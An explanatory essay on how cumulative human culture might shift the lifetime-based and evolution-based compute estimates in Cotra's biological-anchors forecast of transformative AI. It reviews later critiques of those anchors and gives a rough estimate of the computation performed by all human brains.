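# How cultural accumulation changes evolution-based and lifetime-based estimates of the compute needed for AGI

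## What is being estimated, and why would culture matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do. One way to forecast when it will arrive is to estimate how much computation it took nature to produce human intelligence, use that as a first guess at what training an AGI would require, and then work out when a company could afford it. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft that Ajeya Cotra wrote while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

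Researchers can estimate the compute nature used to produce human intelligence in more than one way. In Cotra's report, the evolution-based and lifetime-based estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Neither accounts separately for culture, the knowledge and skill that people pass to one another and improve over generations. If a large part of human ability comes from culture, both estimates may be wrong in opposite directions.

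### Training compute

A programmer can make a computer do a task by writing out every step, but most modern AI is trained instead. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, describes training as trial and error on a huge scale. A speech-recognition model receives a recording, guesses at the words and then gets the right answer. After each guess, the training procedure slightly changes the numbers inside the model so that it will guess better on a similar recording. After millions of repetitions, the model transcribes speech reliably. Nobody has to write down the rules for transcribing speech, but training takes a lot of arithmetic, which costs money.

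Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the rate at which a chip (or, by analogy, a brain) works. People write large totals in powers of ten, so 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 1e26 is a hundred times 1e24. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5e24, roughly eight times as much.

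These estimates focus on compute, although training also needs data, good algorithms and skilled people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gave several reasons for this focus in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report. Researchers had invented many of the successful methods decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only once there was enough compute to run them at scale. Models have also improved in a fairly regular way as their training compute grew. Finally, compute has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. That makes compute convenient to measure, but it isn't evidence about whether compute is what holds AI back.

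The amount of compute a task needs also depends on the methods available, since a better algorithm reaches the same result with less arithmetic. Cotra therefore held the methods fixed and asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model using the architectures and algorithms of 2020. A "transformative" model is one that affects the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition differs slightly from that of AGI, but the two targets are close enough that forecasters routinely use her numbers for both.

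### The brain as an existence proof

In 2020 nobody had trained such a model, so nobody could look up how much compute it took. But there was one working example of general intelligence, the human brain, and some physical process had produced it. Epoch AI's guide calls the brain a "proof of concept" because however much computation went into making it was enough to produce general intelligence.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a condensed version of Cotra's argument, sets out two assumptions needed to get from there to a forecast. Compute has to be the main bottleneck for human-level AI, and AI labs must not be much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. If both hold, labs will be able to build human-level AI once they have about as much compute as nature used, or sooner if they are more efficient. The second assumption is weaker. A brain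 shows that some process succeeded with a given amount of computation, but engineers may not have that process, and a lab that trained for as long as nature did with a worse learning method might not produce human-level AI.

A biological anchor is an amount of computation that a forecaster takes from nature as a starting guess and then adjusts for how today's methods seem to compare with nature's.

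It is hard to decide what counts as the brain's training. Training could mean the learning a brain does as a person grows up, so the lifetime anchor uses the computation that a single human brain performs from birth to about age 32, roughly 1e24 FLOP. Training could also include the long evolutionary search that produced the newborn's brain, so the evolution anchor uses the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, roughly 1e41 FLOP.

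The lifetime and evolution estimates are seventeen orders of magnitude apart. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* treats the lifetime figure as the lower bound of Cotra's range and the evolution figure as the upper bound, as most readers have. Cotra was sceptical of both, and in her final mixture she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Another 65% went to estimates based on the brain's processing speed and the amount of data a neural network of that size would need. These estimates are centred between about 1e32 and 1e37 FLOP, depending on the task.

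### Cumulative culture

The evolution anchor corresponds to the view that natural selection built in a person's abilities, and the lifetime anchor to the view that the person learned them while growing up. But other people had already worked out much of what a person learns while growing up.

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. *Pathways to cultural adaptation* (2023) describes the mechanism. Someone adds a new tool or technique, or slightly improves an existing one. If enough others copy the change, it survives its inventor, and the next person can build on it without reinventing it.

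Individual cleverness is of little help in preparing bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make the root edible. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), which takes the example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, points out that cyanide does serious harm over the long term even in amounts too small to taste. A cook who skipped half the work would eat a meal that seemed fine. For a long while at least, the cook would have no evidence from experience that the tedious steps mattered, and a clever person might well drop them as a waste of time. Copying the procedure faithfully is therefore safer than trying to improve it by reasoning.

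Henrich and Muthukrishna conclude from cases like this that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over generations, not from "innate brainpower or raw computational capacities" (*What Makes Us Smart?*, 2023). They argue that the brain grew in response to culture. Our ancestors added some 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and on this account natural selection favoured those neurons for learning from others and passing things on, rather than for solving problems alone. They also argue that culture gives people tools for thinking as well as recipes. Many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many"; a schoolchild who has been taught written numerals, fractions and long division can solve problems that would have defeated the cleverest people in those societies.

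In an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, volunteers learned practical skills, such as tying rock-climbing knots, in chains where each laboratory "generation" learned from the one before. Some learners had access to several teachers and others to fewer. By the last generation, the worst performer with many teachers did better than the best performer with few. This is strong evidence that access to other people's knowledge can outweigh differences between individuals. But everyone in both groups had a human brain, so the experiment doesn't measure the brain's contribution, which an estimate of evolution's work has to account for. The relevant comparison for that would be a chain of chimpanzees.

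The main rival view is that individual reasoning mattered most. *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker 2010) develops an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore that humans made their living by working out how things cause one another, which let them overcome the defences that plants and animals had evolved. A prey species can change its armour or poison only over many generations, but people, Pinker stresses, devise stratagems such as new traps "on the fly" and test them within their own lifetimes.

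Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its mouth, smoke it with material from old termite nests, and seal any other exits the smoke reveals. On one hunt, after several holes had turned up nothing, a man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened at the surface for the noise. They dug where they heard it and found the animal at once. Using termite nests as fuel looks like tradition, while the vine seems to have been one man's idea. Pinker writes that some of the reasoning was inherited and some improvised, so he accepts that culture plays a part, and he describes intelligence, language and cooperation as evolving together and strengthening one another.

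A stronger view than Pinker's holds that the capacity to reason came first and that culture is simply what such minds produce once they can talk. This view would most weaken any attempt to shift credit from evolution to culture. If building a mind capable of causal reasoning took most of the computation, then the knowledge that accumulated afterwards was a by-product that took little, however impressive it looks. Both camps accept that brains and culture fed each other's growth, so we can't use the manioc and vine examples to decide how to divide the credit. Both examples show that people use inherited knowledge and their own wits, but a forecaster needs to know how much computation it took to produce each.

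### The two-part claim

Put Henrich's thesis next to the anchors and a criticism of both suggests itself.

The argument is that the evolution anchor is too high because it treats all of human intelligence as the product of natural selection over hundreds of millions of years of animal life. If modern people owe much of their ability to culture, then natural selection produced only an ape unusually good at learning from other apes, and human communities developed the rest in far less time. An AI developer trying to match human ability would then have less of evolution's work to reproduce than is counted in the 1e41 FLOP estimate.

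The lifetime anchor, by the same reasoning, is too low. It counts the computation one brain does in about 32 years, but that brain learned writing, arithmetic and the germ theory of disease from other people, who had worked them out through much thought and many failures. The figure of 1e24 FLOP includes the learner's effort to absorb this knowledge but leaves out the effort of the people who produced it.

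The two complaints are consistent with each other, but either could be right without the other. The complaint about the evolution anchor depends on how hard it is to build a brain that can take part in culture at all. If that took nearly all of evolution's compute, there is little to subtract from the estimate. The complaint about the lifetime anchor depends on whether an AI must repeat humanity's search for knowledge or can learn the results from books, as a student does, because the two require very different amounts of compute.

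Forecasters turn a compute requirement into a date for AGI by projecting the growth of effective compute, which is the computation a developer can afford multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an early-2026 review of Cotra's forecast, reports that she had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, while the actual rate from 2020 to 2025 was nearer 10.7. Growing by seventeen orders of magnitude takes about 31 years at the slower rate and between 16 and 17 at the faster one. Each factor of ten that culture adds to or removes from an estimate therefore shifts the forecast date of AGI by roughly one to two years, as long as such growth continues.

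If only the objection to the evolution anchor is right, the top of the range comes down and the very late dates lose support. If only the objection to the lifetime anchor is right, the route to AGI that needs the least compute is ruled out and the earliest dates become harder to defend. If both are right, the estimates move towards the middle, where Cotra had already put most of her weight, and her central date would hardly change. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the forecast, with its median in the 2050s, went wrong because Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

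That is a fair warning against expecting too much from a correction for culture, but it applies to the middle of the forecast. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way of setting limits on when AGI might come, and for that purpose the ends of the range matter most. He also regards the evolution anchor as very conservative because machine learning can make progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection, a reason unrelated to culture. Anyone who wants to lower the figure on cultural grounds has to show that culture reduces it further.

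## How are the lifetime and evolution estimates calculated?

Cotra calculates each figure with one multiplication in Part 3 of her report, where she works out how much training compute each anchor implies. She rounds nearly every input to a power of ten. Adjusting the results takes more judgement. She raised the lifetime figure by four orders of magnitude in two steps and left the evolution figure unchanged, although she saw reasons to lower it.

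### The lifetime anchor

Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. She puts the brain's processing rate at about 1e15 FLOP/s, so:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The number of seconds is hardly disputed, and counting from conception would make little difference. The processing rate is much less certain. It comes from a separate study by Joe Carlsmith, whose estimates range from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. That range puts the compute for a lifetime between 1e21 FLOP, a few hundred times less than was used to train GPT-3, and 7e30 FLOP.

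Even the middle figure is small by the standards of machine learning. In 2019 DeepMind used about 1e23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, for around a million dollars. Taken literally, the lifetime anchor implies that ten times as much compute would have been enough to train a transformative model. Cotra gives four reasons for expecting the real requirement to be higher.

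AI models already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which would take a human reader about 3,000 years, or roughly a hundred of Cotra's 32-year lifetimes. OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota had 200 lifetimes of practice, and AlphaStar had 10,000. None of these models was transformative, and Cotra saw no sign that a more capable one would need less experience.

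She also thought that a transformative model would have to do about ten times as much computation per second as the brain, because the architectures of 2020 seemed somewhat worse than nature's. Making a model ten times larger increases the compute needed to train it about a hundredfold, because the model does more arithmetic for each second of experience and also needs more seconds of experience to set its additional parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.

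Her third reason is an analogy with other technologies. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to the report, had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but they cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thinks a brain's FLOP/s is more like the energy an invention uses to run, and the FLOP of a whole upbringing is more like the cost of making it, so the larger penalty seems right for a lifetime.

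Finally, evolution may have given babies some innate knowledge of what faces look like, how languages are structured, where one object ends and another begins, and how things fall. Engineers might be able to build the same knowledge into a model, but they would probably spend some compute on trial and error to find out how. Otherwise, the model would have to learn it at the beginning.

Cotra settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on three orders of magnitude, which gives a median of 1e27 FLOP. She didn't assign a number to each reason and add them up, and the reasons overlap, since a model's size partly determines how much experience it needs. GPT-3's hundred lifetimes alone would support two orders of magnitude and AlphaStar's ten thousand would support four, so three is a fair but imprecise reading of her evidence. Her distribution around that median is very wide, with a long tail towards higher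 figures.

One might expect culture to appear in the fourth reason. Cotra allows for what a baby inherits from evolution, but her adjustments in Part 3 include no similar allowance for what a child inherits from other people. The closest she comes is an aside about training AI with human feedback. She observes that small children work for the immediate approval of adults, and that adults can approve of homework and tooth-brushing, whose benefits come much later. This describes one way culture gets passed on well, but she uses it only as an analogy for training methods, and it doesn't affect the 1e24 figure.

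This omission doesn't show that 1e27 is too low, because a thousandfold increase could cover many factors that Cotra didn't list. Her evidence about data also already involves culture, since people wrote the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 was trained on. She treats that quantity of data as a sign of how inefficiently the model learns. It could equally be a sign of how much inherited knowledge the model absorbed, and her figures don't separate the two.

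### The "efficient markets" cut

Cotra also had an economic objection to the lifetime anchor. If a transformative model needed only about 1e24 or 1e25 FLOP, many companies could have paid for one by 2020. None had, and AI was not yet earning the enormous sums such a model would bring in. Either these companies had all overlooked an extremely profitable investment or the requirement was higher. She calls this an "efficient markets" argument, after the idea in economics that obvious opportunities for profit don't stay unclaimed for long.

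She gave no probability to anything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP in any anchor's distribution. Between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, she reduced the probability by an amount that shrinks steadily as compute rises, and she made no reduction above 1e27. These reductions removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. They removed about 10% from one other anchor and less than 5% from each of the rest.

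The argument is sound, but only if companies know what to build. A firm can't exploit a cheap route to transformative AI until somebody has worked out the method, and in 2020 few firms had spent even $30 million on a single training run. So the cut is evidence about what firms believed and could do at the time, but little evidence about how efficiently a brain learns.

Cotra also described two ways the lifetime anchor could turn out to be right, though she thought both unlikely. In the first, a model far smaller than the brain, running at perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s, could do transformative work after training on tasks that give feedback within seconds. In the second, researchers could find a way within two to five years to make a brain-sized model learn from far fewer examples than existing trends implied.

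### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor pessimistically assumes that engineers would need almost as much compute as rerunning natural selection from a very primitive start, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. The estimate is therefore the length of time that nervous systems have existed multiplied by their combined rate of computation at a typical moment.

To estimate how long nervous systems have been evolving, Cotra notes that almost all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is about 2e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16.

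For the computation she looks mainly at nematodes, a group of tiny roundworms. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any moment, and she takes the middle figure. The best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she credits each worm with 10,000 FLOP/s. All the nematodes together then perform 1e21 × 1e4 = 1e25 FLOP/s, and the total is:

1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

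Human brains add too little computation to change the evolution estimate of 1e41 FLOP. Seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform 7e24 FLOP/s, not far short of the total for worms. But there have been billions of humans for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, whereas populations of very small animals have probably stayed about the same throughout. Even if seven billion people had been alive for the whole of the last two million years, their brains would have performed about 4e38 FLOP, less than half of one per cent of the total.

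The figure therefore depends largely on the number of nematodes. Uncertainty about that number alone could move the figure to 1e40 or 1e42, and Cotra says she hadn't investigated her inputs very thoroughly.

She thought a developer could do better than evolution. The number of animals alive depends on how many a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search for intelligence would use. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since it depends partly on luck. A designer could run smaller populations and test them directly for the abilities that matter. By the same reasoning she used to raise the lifetime anchor, these points should lower the evolution anchor, but she left its median at 1e41 and only made the distribution fall off more slowly towards lower figures.

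She ignored the savings partly because she wanted to keep the report simple and had thought about this anchor the least. She might also have counted too little computation, because she left out the cell types that came before true neurons, and for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Ignoring the savings was "an easy fudge" to make up for whatever she had missed. She also wanted the estimate to be consistent with the rest of her model. Another of her anchors, which assumes modern training methods and a very demanding task, already came out at 1e38, and lowering the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude would have put it below that one. That would be odd, because the evolution anchor is meant to describe a world in which engineers' methods work worse. She also expected some machine-learning researchers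 to say that even 1e41 was too low.

In the evolution anchor, Cotra roughly offsets the compute savings she believed were available against compute requirements she hadn't counted, without estimating either. A critic who lowers the anchor to account for culture is adjusting a number that she already thought might be too high for other reasons.

### How much weight each anchor gets

Cotra has four more anchors. Three are neural-network anchors, which start from a model about ten times larger than the brain and extrapolate how much training it would need. They differ in effective horizon length, the amount of experience the model needs to get one useful learning signal, which ranges from seconds to years. The genome anchor also uses a horizon of years, but sets the model's parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million.

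| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after the cut | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none | 10% |

She reached the evolution anchor's 10% by subtraction. She first judged it about 90% likely that evolution's compute or less would be enough with 2020 methods, if developers had the data and training environments they needed. She then judged it about 80% likely that the long-horizon figure or less would be enough, which left 10% for the gap between them. The remaining 10%, in the bottom row, covers the possibility that no anchor is high enough, in which case she forecasts no transformative AI this century. She could accept someone putting 25% there, but she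 couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

Her best argument for keeping that last number small is that, on her figures, the whole of AlphaStar's training amounts to less than one second of evolution. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, whose training Epoch AI put at 2.1e25 FLOP, or about two seconds of computation by the worms in the evolution estimate. A reader replying to *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* goes further and says that a theory which fits the success of deep learning this badly isn't worth considering at all. That is too strong if the anchor serves only as an upper bound, since an upper bound can be far too high and still be valid. But the poor fit is a good reason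 not to treat 1e41 FLOP as a best guess.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two models of AI progress that came after the original forecast, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, used the same method to estimate the compute needed for AGI. An error in an anchor could therefore carry over into them.

### Karnofsky's reading of the anchors as bounds

Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's method with climate modeling. Climate scientists try to include every major influence on temperature, so their model's output is a best guess at the actual temperature. Cotra leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data or whether somebody invents a much better algorithm. Her main forecasts also treat transformative AI as the product of one huge run of blind trial and error. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will build it that way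 and expects many narrower systems to improve and combine until they can automate enough of science.

Karnofsky uses the anchors to judge when the absence of transformative AI would become surprising. Cotra projected that by 2100 it would be affordable to perform as many computations as all the animals in history. Karnofsky would be significantly surprised if researchers with that much compute, and eighty years to solve the other problems, failed to develop transformative AI. He estimated its probability as at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, and about two in three by 2100. He said he would struggle to understand anyone who put the 2100 figure below one in three or above 90%.

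These are loose bounds. A forecaster who gives transformative AI a two-in-three chance by 2100 still allows a one-in-three chance that developers will have evolution's compute and no transformative AI. Cotra put the chance that evolution's compute would not be enough at only 10%, but she assumed, unlike Karnofsky, that the data and environments were available. Karnofsky makes a similar distinction in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wanted to discard the anchors. Yudkowsky argued that AI advances through new ideas, so nobody can learn when it will arrive by extrapolating the methods of 2020. Karnofsky replies that most of this criticism targets assumptions about how AI will be built that the report explicitly doesn't make.

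On his reading, 1e41 is still a ceiling if it is too high, though a less useful one, but not if it is too low. Most technical criticism of the evolution anchor has been that the estimate is too low, and none of the corrections below involves culture.

### Does the environment need simulating too?

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere accepts that a developer who reran evolution would have a high chance of getting something as intelligent as people. But he objects that Cotra counts only the compute for the neurons. Neurons fire in response to something, so a simulation of evolution also needs an environment with things for its animals to see, eat and flee from. When DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo, it had to compute the state of the board as well as the workings of the model. The board took almost no compute,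 but a habitat might take a great deal.

Sempere leaves the size of the error open. The environments he suggests range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5e11 FLOP/s, to a whole planet simulated as finely as meteorologists now simulate the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the total compute for such worlds by supposing that the hardware runs for a billion years, which gives 5e27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4e29 or more for an atmospheric simulation. Adding even 4e29 FLOP to the evolution estimate of 1e41 changes it by less than one part in a hundred billion, so on these figures the objection is correct but has no practical effect on the estimate.

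But these estimates assume that every animal on Earth shares a single copy of the game. The worms' brains together perform 1e25 FLOP/s, as much as 20 trillion copies of Minecraft. There are 1e21 worms, so the environment would need more compute than the brains if each copy held fewer than 50 million worms, and it's hard to imagine one copy holding anywhere near that many. So the estimates don't resolve Sempere's worry. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the problem with him, sensibly suggests that an extra 10% would be negligible given the uncertainty, a factor of ten would be a mistake and a factor of 1e10 would be a disaster.

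Ahuja and Schmidt spent about twenty hours trying to better estimate the compute needed to simulate evolution's environment, then gave up. The estimate depends on how small and crude a simulated world could be and still produce intelligence. They observe that this is speculation, whereas the evolution anchor was appealing because it was based on what had actually produced intelligence. Jennifer Lin, another critic whose review they summarise, adds that evolution searched through a far wider variety of brain designs than AI researchers do, which might also raise the compute needed, though she gives no figure.

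*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* makes the most extreme correction. It argues that evolution works by changing DNA, so a true upper bound should cover everything down to the molecules. It multiplies ten billion people by 1e28 atoms each, by a million to cover other life and the environment, and by 1e16 seconds at one FLOP per atom per second, which gives 1e60 FLOP. As Ahuja and Schmidt say, one FLOP is almost certainly too little to simulate an atom for a second, and nothing supports the factor of a million. The larger problem is that a developer who wants an intelligent system has no reason to compute the position of each atom in a worm's gut.

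### Estimates from energy

Ege Erdil, an AI forecasting researcher, avoids the question of what to simulate by asking how much computation the Earth's energy could have supported. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he starts with an energy budget of about 4e24 joules a year. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. At the temperature of deep space, the budget would allow about 1e47 erasures a year.

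He then lowers this figure for four reasons. A single FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. Real physical systems fall short of the limit by four or five orders of magnitude. Evolution uses only a small part of the energy, which removes another two or three orders of magnitude. The Earth is also about a hundred times warmer than deep space, and erasure takes more energy at higher temperatures, so he removes two more. This leaves about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. The total ranges from 1e43 if every reduction is at its highest to 1e46 if every one is at its lowest.

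Erdil's result is 10,000 times Cotra's figure, but the two don't conflict, because his method covers any information processing that living things might have done, and neurons are only part of that. His result limits how far Cotra could have undercounted the neurons. It doesn't include the compute needed to simulate an environment, because a computer may need much more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used.

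In their 2023 review, a draft from a part-time mentorship project, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the estimate by replacing the theoretical limit with the energy efficiency of a person. The human body burns a known amount of energy while its brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s, and the average joule of sunlight falling on the Earth surely produced less computation than a joule of human food. Their upper bound is 2e40 FLOP if they count the whole body's energy and 6e40 if they count only the brain's, both slightly below Cotra's 1e41. Their best guesses are about 2e37 and 9e37.

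These numbers deserve caution because their stated inputs give a different result. A body runs on roughly 100 watts, so a brain performing 1e15 FLOP/s gets about 1e13 FLOP from each joule. Erdil's energy budget over a billion years is 4e33 joules, and multiplying the two gives 4e46 FLOP. Getting 2e40 would require assuming that only about one joule in two million was used for computing. The same multiplication for a single year gives 4e37, close to their best guesses, so the factor of a billion years may have been left out. With that factor restored, and with Erdil's deduction for energy that evolution never used, the method gives around 1e44 FLOP. It would then agree with Erdil, and 2e40 would not be a safe upper bound.

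### Luck and observer selection

Erdil also raises a problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that no measurement on Earth can remove. Evolution may have run on a vast number of planets and produced general intelligence on very few. Anyone asking how hard this was must live on one of those few, so we would find ourselves on a planet where evolution succeeded however unlikely success was. The fact that 1e41 FLOP was enough here therefore doesn't mean it would usually be enough.

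To estimate the size of the correction, Erdil borrows a model from the economist Robin Hanson in which an expanding civilisation arises on about one planet in 1e20, after life has passed through about six very unlikely "hard steps". With six hard steps, the chance of completing them all rises roughly as the sixth power of the time available, so a developer could match the odds of simulating 1e20 separate planets with a single run about 2,000 times longer. With fewer steps, the run would have to be longer and the correction would be larger. Erdil concludes that the correction is probably within six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor between 1e41 and 1e47.

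All of this depends on Hanson's model. One reply to Erdil's post warns that anyone who reasons this way about planets must also consider whether most observers like us live in simulations. Erdil gives a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model, the hard steps fall at roughly even intervals, so the most recent one would have happened around 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last ten million years, as Erdil argues, they came much too late and too quickly to have been hard steps, and we would not have needed luck to get them.

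## How much computation lies behind human culture?

Neither of Cotra's two multiplications includes a term for culture, but her method can be used to estimate one. She estimates that a single brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds. Multiplying that by the number of people who have ever lived gives the total computation of all human brains, which is an upper bound on the computation that thinking contributed to human knowledge. This total is illustrative and isn't one of Cotra's anchors. Nobody has measured how much of that thinking built culture.

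### Every human brain so far

Demographers have no data for more than 99% of the time humans have existed, so any head count depends on assumptions. In the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub start at about 190,000 BCE. They take rough population figures for a series of later dates, suppose steady growth in between, and apply a birth rate to each period. For everything up to the year 1 they use 80 births a year per 1,000 people, about twice what counts as a high rate today. Their total is about 117 billion people, or 1.2e11, so:

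1.2e11 people × 1e9 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 1e35 FLOP

That is eleven orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor and six below the evolution anchor.

A billion seconds is 32 years, but Kaneda and Haub think life expectancy at birth was only about ten years for most of history. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, consider that much too low, because average life expectancy in hunter-gatherer societies is over 30. They multiplied the Bureau's births in each period by a life expectancy for that period and got 3.7 trillion years of human life. That is 1.2e20 seconds, or 31 years per person, which gives 1e35 FLOP again. Their method is inconsistent, because the Bureau's birth count is so high only because it assumes short lives, and longer lives should go with fewer births. Using the Bureau's short lives instead, Fabiano and Clare get 2.5 trillion years, or 8e34 FLOP.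 The choice of life expectancy hardly matters for a figure rounded to a power of ten, and neither does the head count, which ranges from 46 to 117 billion in the sources they found.

The starting date may be too late. According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), the anthropologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault concluded that our ancestors began to accumulate technical knowledge rapidly around 600,000 years ago, some 400,000 years before the Bureau's first humans. But early populations were small. If a million people had been alive throughout those 400,000 years, they would have added 0.4 trillion years of life, roughly a tenth of Fabiano and Clare's total.

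The brain's processing rate is far less certain than any of this. Carlsmith's range of 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s would put the total anywhere from 1e32 to nearly 1e42 FLOP. But a different rate changes the lifetime anchor by the same factor, so the gap between one lifetime and all lifetimes stays at eleven orders of magnitude, which is the number of people. The total is also six orders of magnitude below the evolution figure, but that gap is less certain because the evolution figure depends on how many worms there are and how much each one computes.

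The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) to judge whether a future civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate all its ancestors. He estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 1e33 to 1e36 operations, assuming the brain performs 1e14 to 1e17 operations per second. Multiplying those rates by 1.2e20 seconds gives 1e34 to 1e37 operations, so his range looks about ten times too low. He noted that an error of several orders of magnitude wouldn't affect his argument, and the tenfold difference doesn't much affect the comparison here either.

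### How much of the thinking left a trace?

People use their brains mostly to see, to move, to get along with the neighbours and to learn what everyone around them already knows. Very little of this adds anything to what the next generation inherits. If only some fraction of human thought left a lasting trace, the computation behind culture falls in proportion:

| Share of thought that left a trace | Computation (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above one lifetime | Orders of magnitude below evolution |
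|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1e35 | 11 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1e33 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1e31 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1e29 | 5 | 12 |

If everyone contributed equally, a share of 1 in 10,000 would mean that each person spent about 28 hours of a 32-year life on thoughts that lasted. The share would be the same if 12 million people spent their whole lives on such thoughts and everyone else contributed nothing. Either way, the total is about 370 million years of thinking. For comparison, Fabiano and Clare estimate that people have spent about 3 billion years drinking coffee. It is hard to say whether 1 in 10,000 is too high or too low, because that depends on what counts as a contribution.

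It is hard to decide whether failed attempts should count. If ninety-nine people fail to smelt iron and the hundredth succeeds, only the hundredth person's thinking survives in the recipe, but a search could have skipped the other ninety-nine only by knowing in advance where to look. Counting failures raises the share considerably. Cotra's evolution anchor also includes the firing of every worm's neurons, whether or not the worm left descendants, so her 1e41 FLOP should be compared with the untrimmed 1e35. Comparing it with 1e31 would exclude wasted computation from the estimate for culture while including it in the estimate for evolution.

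### Why FLOP measure cultural search poorly

Even knowing the right share would give a forecaster only a rough measure of the search. People duplicated much of the effort. Two groups that never trade may each invent the same fish trap, which takes twice the computation but yields only one invention. The yield has also varied enormously over time. By Fabiano and Clare's table, about three quarters of all human life-years had passed by 1750, before most of modern science and industry existed.

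Forgetting is harder to account for. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) attributes 15% of all human experience to people now living, and describes writing, communication and memory as a "flawed channel" for inheriting the rest. How much is inherited depends on how people are grouped. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes a feedback in which larger populations keep more skills alive and those skills feed more people. A small population can stay stuck at a low level of culture while a large one with the same kind of brain stays at a high level. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models contact between separate populations and finds that migration alone can set off a burst of invention. A thousand people in one connected region may therefore produce much more culture than a thousand in twenty isolated bands, although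 their brains perform the same number of FLOP.

Much of the search for better practices also happened outside people's heads. The test of a bitter manioc recipe was its effect on people who ate the result for years. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes a whole population of individuals with fairly weak intelligence inventing and selecting practices over many generations. Even the dinner fork and the paper clip went through a series of inferior versions. Part of this process took place in bodies, crops and seasons, which a count of brain operations leaves out. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Sempere similarly objects that the evolution anchor leaves out the animals' surroundings, which were also part of the process. More chips won't replace a ten-year feeding trial unless somebody can simulate the trial accurately.

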